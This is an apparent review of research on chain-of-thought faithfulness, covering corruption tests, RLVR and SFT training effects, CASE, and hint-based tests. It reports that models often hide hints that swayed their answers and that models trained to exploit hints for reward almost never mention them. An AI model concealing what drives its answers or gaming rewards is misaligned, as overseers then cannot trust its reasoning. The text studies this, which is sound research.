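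The choice of tasks explains more. When Yu and colleagues repeated their training on the hardest problems in the MATH collection, CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and accuracy from 11% to 56%. Among the 40 puzzles, CIR rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. This fits the earlier finding that models depend on their written steps when they can't solve a task without them.

The tasks don't explain everything, because the R-ATE of corrupted steps fell on MATH500 after RLVR, and MATH500 comes from the same collection. A model that has become better at math may be better at repairing scrambled digits, which would lower the R-ATE but not CIR.

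The studies also seem to disagree about SFT, but they used it differently. Yu and colleagues chose eight puzzles on which CIR had been close to zero and asked OpenAI's o3-mini to write solutions as if teaching a student. They trained the model on the reasoning in these solutions but not on the final answers, and then applied RLVR. CIR ended at about 0.05 without the solutions, roughly 0.18 to 0.28 with two or eight, and about 0.4 with 64. Using 512 solutions did not raise it further. Accuracy also improved, from about 30% without solutions to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets.

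The Mistral model, by contrast, had gone through general instruction tuning. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also suggests that the kind of SFT matters. In its Llama 3.2-3B experiments, SFT on explicit reasoning raised the faithfulness of the model's reasoning before reinforcement learning began, and SFT on final answers alone was no substitute. Distillation also uses explicit reasoning, yet the distilled 32-billion-parameter model had no more causal chains than the instruction-tuned one. The distilled model didn't go through RLVR afterwards, though, so it isn't a direct test of the training sequence that worked on the puzzles.

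*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) adds to the doubts about RLVR. It inserted a flawed argument at the start of a model's reasoning and checked how the model continued. To pass, a model had to give reasoning and an answer that agreed, both with and without the insertion, unless it explained a change of mind. The insertion also had to change the conclusion of the reasoning or the answer. Across 12 open reasoning models, 49.7% of outputs failed, mostly because the reasoning and answer didn't agree. Comparisons within model families suggest that SFT tends to preserve faithfulness and that adding RLVR can reduce it, even when accuracy stays high.

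This test is stricter than the ones behind the causal types. A model fails if it gives the right answer but doesn't say that it overrode the flawed argument, although many users would welcome that answer. *RFEval* therefore doesn't contradict the finding that RLVR makes models more resistant to hints. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that the reasoning of models that process both images and text also generally became less faithful during reinforcement learning.

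### Training aimed at the link itself

If rewarding correct answers doesn't reliably make the reasoning steps affect the answer, developers can reward that effect directly. Yu and colleagues added CIR to the usual RLVR reward, estimating it at only ten points in the reasoning to save computation. CIR rose, a second model could recover the answer from the reasoning more often, and accuracy stayed about the same.

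A high CIR doesn't mean that the reasoning is sound. In one published example, the model had to find the fewest swaps that would make a string of ones and zeros alternate. After training with the CIR reward, it wrote out two lists of mostly three-digit numbers with no apparent connection to the string and answered 557. In the image-and-text study, rewarding only correct answers with consistent reasoning helped keep the two in agreement, but training could still lead the model to rely on shortcuts.

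Another approach is to change how the model learns from its reward. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compares four such changes with ordinary reinforcement learning on arithmetic problems that come with hints. The changes made the answer depend more on the steps and less directly on the prompt, and the models mentioned the hints more often. One of the four also made the model substantially more accurate when the hint was wrong.

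Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, built their method directly on the three variables from the 2024 study. They start with ordinary SFT on reasoning and answers, then add three kinds of altered examples:

- The instruction stays the same, but the steps lead to a different answer, which the model must give.
- The instruction contains a misleading cue, but the steps and answer stay correct.
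- The instruction is missing, so the model must answer from the steps alone.

On the altered examples, the model learns only from the answer, so it doesn't learn to write the false reasoning. When the trained model is used, CASE also stops it from looking back at the instruction while it writes the answer. Across three models and four benchmarks, CASE improved faithfulness by an average of 37% over the best competing method, with similar accuracy.

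Training a model to follow whatever steps it is given may also make it less likely to correct a mistake in them. Blocking the instruction does not guarantee that the answer comes from the written steps alone. The model reads the instruction while it writes those steps, and the internal states it builds up can carry information that never appears in the text. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and use separate tests that alter the visible steps to check whether the text itself supports the answer.

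## Do such tests show how a model normally reaches its answer?

Bao and colleagues altered a model's reasoning steps, then used the results to infer how the model uses its own steps. This inference is weaker if they chose alterations that were likely to have an effect, or if altering the steps changes how the model works. Even a sound test of whether the steps affect the answer doesn't show whether they accurately describe how the model reached it.

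### How the corruptions were chosen

In an appendix, Bao and colleagues describe how they chose to corrupt the reasoning for logic problems. They tried negating a third of the statements at the beginning, middle or end. Changing the beginning or middle made no significant difference, so they used the end. They also tried mixing up names and reordering the steps, but the model then usually disregarded the altered reasoning and started a new line of its own. They argue that their chosen edits disrupt the steps while still getting the model to continue from the reasoning it was given.

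Choosing an edit because it has an effect makes the final results more likely to show one. On ProofWriter, FOLIO and LogiQA, the evidence from corrupted steps therefore covers only the last third of the reasoning. That third may include the conclusion itself. If it does, a model that only restated the final line would appear to have reasoned.

This defence has merit, because we learn little about the supplied steps from a model that abandons them and writes its own. We should also expect early edits to have little effect, because the later statements stayed in place. If each step follows from the one before and the answer follows from the last, negating the first step and leaving the last one intact shouldn't change the answer.

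Tests that delete the later steps show the opposite pattern. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered one step in a correct solution, removed everything after it and made the model continue. Google's Gemma-2-9B then gave a wrong answer in 33.5% of cases when the altered step came a quarter of the way through, 27.4% at the halfway point and 22.5% at three quarters. The rate also rose with the number of steps left to write, from 19.7% with one or two to 41.0% with nine or more. Early steps can therefore have a large effect on the answer through the steps that follow them, but the 2024 study tests only the effect of the completed reasoning on the answer.

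Different types of edits can even lead to opposite conclusions about whether a model's answer depends on its written steps. On GSM8K, scrambling the digits in the steps made nearly all of GPT-3.5's answers wrong. When Jia and Mu changed a single number or operation in Gemma's solutions to GSM8K problems, only 3.9% of the continuations ended in a wrong answer. The models differ, but GPT-3.5 also had to answer from steps full of wrong numbers, while Gemma faced one error and could work around it. On a harder set of arithmetic problems, altered numbers led Gemma to a wrong answer in 64.5% of cases.

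### When an edit changes the mechanism

A model might also rely on its steps until someone alters them. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Schrödinger’s CoT* using GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The model had to add two three-digit numbers, which it might be able to do with or without written steps. The researchers put its reasoning into a fixed format and made 256 versions with different numbers. For 111 + 435, the reasoning splits 435 into 400, 30 and 5, adds these one at a time to get 511, 541 and 546, states the sum, and then repeats it as the number to output.

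In their first experiment, Kang and colleagues changed one number in the written steps and checked the next result. If 511 + 30 becomes 611 + 30, a model that works from the text should write 641. Averaged over five steps, the model gave the result that followed from the edit in 39.3% of cases. At a step where it only had to copy the final sum, it wrote the altered number about half the time and the original otherwise. They conclude that in at least half of these cases the model had determined its answer independently of the written steps.

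Their appendix complicates this conclusion. In the written reasoning, the number 511 appears twice, first as the result of one addition and then as the start of the next. Changing only the second occurrence altered the next result in 21.1% of cases, but changing both altered it every time. Changing only the last number in the reasoning never changed the final answer, but changing the sum in both places where it is stated at the end did so in 99.2% of cases. The model almost always followed the text when the two copies agreed, so a test that edits only one copy can miss a strong dependence on the text.

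In the second experiment, the model continued freely after the edit. The researchers labelled 60 continuations by hand and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 label all 3,072.

| Continuation | What the model did after the error | By hand | By Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | pointed out the error and fixed it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Follow-through | carried the error through to a wrong answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |
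| Recovery | added a step that led back to the right answer | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Override | reasoned with the error, then gave the right answer anyway | 13.3% | 6.0% |

In one recovery, the model rewrote 252 + 175 as 252 + 500 − 325, which makes little sense unless it already had the total. Kang and colleagues count recovery and override as justification and the other two as signs of reasoning. But they acknowledge that corrections are ambiguous. The model may have rechecked the sum, or it may have detected a conflict with an answer it had already worked out internally.

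The next two experiments tested whether editing the text had changed how the model worked. Both examined the second addition in the reasoning, where the model gave the result that followed from the edit in only 21.1% of cases. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the researchers inserted the model's internal representation of the altered number at one layer at a time. At layers 5 to 19, the model mostly gave the result that followed from the edit. At earlier or later layers, it mostly gave the original result. The researchers suggest that the early layers detect inconsistencies. A change inserted after those layers would go undetected, but one inserted too late would have no effect because the model would already have determined the result.

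They then controlled the model's attention, which determines how much it draws on each earlier token. They recorded attention patterns from 20 other additions without edits and forced the model to use them on the edited problems. The share of results that followed from the edit rose from 21.1% to 73.3%. When the patterns came from 20 edited additions instead, the share was 14.7%, so forcing the attention didn't by itself cause the increase. The model seems to rely on this step in ordinary runs and to draw on it less when it contains an error.

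A null result can therefore mean that the model never used the steps, or that the edit made it stop using them. It is uncertain how often the edit is the reason. The attention result comes from one model on an easy task, and it doesn't hold for every step. At the copying step, attention patterns from unedited runs made the model less likely to follow the edit.

Other reasoning models also react to altered steps. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, edited the reasoning of nine open models on problems that all of them had solved. The models usually still reached the right answer. Expressions of doubt, which made up 15.3% of sentences in unedited reasoning, became more common right after most kinds of edit and returned to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrasing the reasoning instead reduced doubt, and it lowered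 accuracy more consistently than any other edit, even though the content stayed the same.

Models that react in these ways may still be unable to tell that someone has tampered with their reasoning. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) asked four open models whether their reasoning had been modified. The models did no better than chance without a warning that this might have happened, and generally only slightly better with one. Even when warned, they often failed to detect that the whole second half was missing. This is compatible with the results on GPT-OSS-20B, because a model can respond to a wrong sum without being able to report that someone planted it. The edits also differed, since Napa and colleagues mostly deleted, reworded or replaced steps, or added irrelevant ones, whereas scrambled digits and negated statements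 create contradictions.

The 2024 finding on addition holds up fairly well against this objection. GPT-3.5 did no better with golden reasoning, which contains no errors to detect, and it often reached the right total after faulty steps of its own. The objection is more serious when the main evidence is that corrupted steps did no significant harm, as with GPT-4 on FOLIO and LogiQA, or with DeepSeek-R1's thinking in the follow-up. Those models may normally use their reasoning and repair or bypass it when it is damaged. Cutting the reasoning short, as Yu and colleagues did, avoids planting errors but forces the model to answer earlier than it normally would.

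### The missing question

The causal diagrams have no variable for the question because Bao and colleagues kept it the same throughout each experiment. This was reasonable, since a different question has a different right answer, which would make accuracy before and after the change hard to compare. But it also means the diagrams have no separate arrow for a direct path from the question to the answer.

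In the causal chain, Bao and colleagues call the steps the only cause of the answer. Their tests can show that changing the instruction makes no detectable difference once the steps are fixed, but they can't show the same for the question. A model that uses the steps but also works out part of the answer from the question could still be labelled a causal chain.

GPT-3.5's causal chain on FOLIO may be such a case. The model got 58.8% of the problems right with its own steps, 49.5% with corrupted steps and 50.5% when it answered directly. Its accuracy with corrupted steps was thus close to its accuracy with no steps, as one would expect if it got many of its answers from the question. It could also have got some of them from the uncorrupted parts of the steps. On GSM8K, by contrast, having the question did little to restore the model's accuracy when its steps were corrupted.

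One could test for the missing arrow from question to answer by giving a model one question with the steps for another. If the steps alone caused the answer, the answer should match the steps.

### Steps can cause an answer without explaining it

The 2024 study combined two kinds of test from the year before. The corruption tests come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), in which Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or added mistakes to it. They found that models relied heavily on the reasoning in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others. The hint tests come from Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin's team put misleading cues in prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert, and found that the cues influenced models' answers without appearing in the written reasoning.

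Bao and colleagues borrowed the planted hint but not the check on whether the reasoning mentions it. That check wasn't possible in their hint experiments, because they added the hint after the steps were in place. In ordinary use, a hint comes first and can shape the steps. Suppose a user suggests option B, and the model writes an argument for B and bases its answer on it. This is a perfect causal chain, because the instruction affects the answer only through the steps. But if the argument never mentions the suggestion, a reader won't learn what decided the answer. A causal chain can therefore be unfaithful, although Bao and colleagues expect it to produce faithful reasons.

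In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how often this kind of omission happens. According to Young, they added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions and checked whether models acknowledged the hints that had influenced their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct outcomes raised these rates only modestly before the gains levelled off. Models that learned during training to exploit hints for rewards mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

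Young repeated the test on 12 open reasoning models, including some from early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions with and without hints that pointed to a wrong option. The hints included a professor's supposed opinion, a claim that the model had chosen the option before, and an answer key hidden in the question's metadata. Models switched to the suggested option in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models were least likely to acknowledge the claim about their own earlier choice (35.5%).

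These rates depend heavily on how researchers run the test. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, almost twice that of Chen and colleagues, perhaps because the hints were more explicit and the standard for counting a hint as acknowledged was looser. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, reported 59% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. When Young graded the same responses with a second method, the overall rate rose to 82.6%, and the rate for Qwen3.5-27B rose from 68.3% to 98.9%.

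Training a model to depend on its steps doesn't necessarily make it disclose a hint. *CRoS* (2026) reports that models trained with earlier rewards for a causal link between reasoning and answer often gave plausible arguments for a hinted answer without acknowledging the hint's influence. In published examples, a model trained with one such reward switched from a right answer to the hinted wrong one without mentioning the hint, while the model trained with the paper's new method mentioned it. These examples were selected, so they don't show how common the problem is.

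*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) criticises hint tests, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. It takes responses that failed a hint test, replaces the reasoning with three dots, and counts the reasoning as faithful if the answer changes. A response can thus fail the hint test because its reasoning doesn't mention the hint, yet pass this one because its answer depends on the reasoning. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that hint tests plant one known cue and measure one predefined behaviour. But *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also reports unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks, without planted cues, and finds that reasoning models do better but still aren't entirely faithful.

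If a model's answer doesn't depend on its written steps, that doesn't prove the steps are unfaithful either. Jia and Mu note that a model could solve a problem internally in the way its steps describe, even if the written text doesn't influence the answer. Both kinds of test use only what the model writes. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports a similar point from Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank, that existing tests can be seen as measuring whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how it works internally.

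Tests of dependence may also partly measure skill. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks they tested, but larger models may need the written steps less often. Oliver Bentham and colleagues (2024) challenged the measure in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, which Bao and colleagues cite for how much the measure varies under small changes. Not every measure has this problem. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between its measures of unfaithfulness and whether answers were correct, although unfaithfulness at the answer step did tend to rise with the model's uncertainty about its answer.
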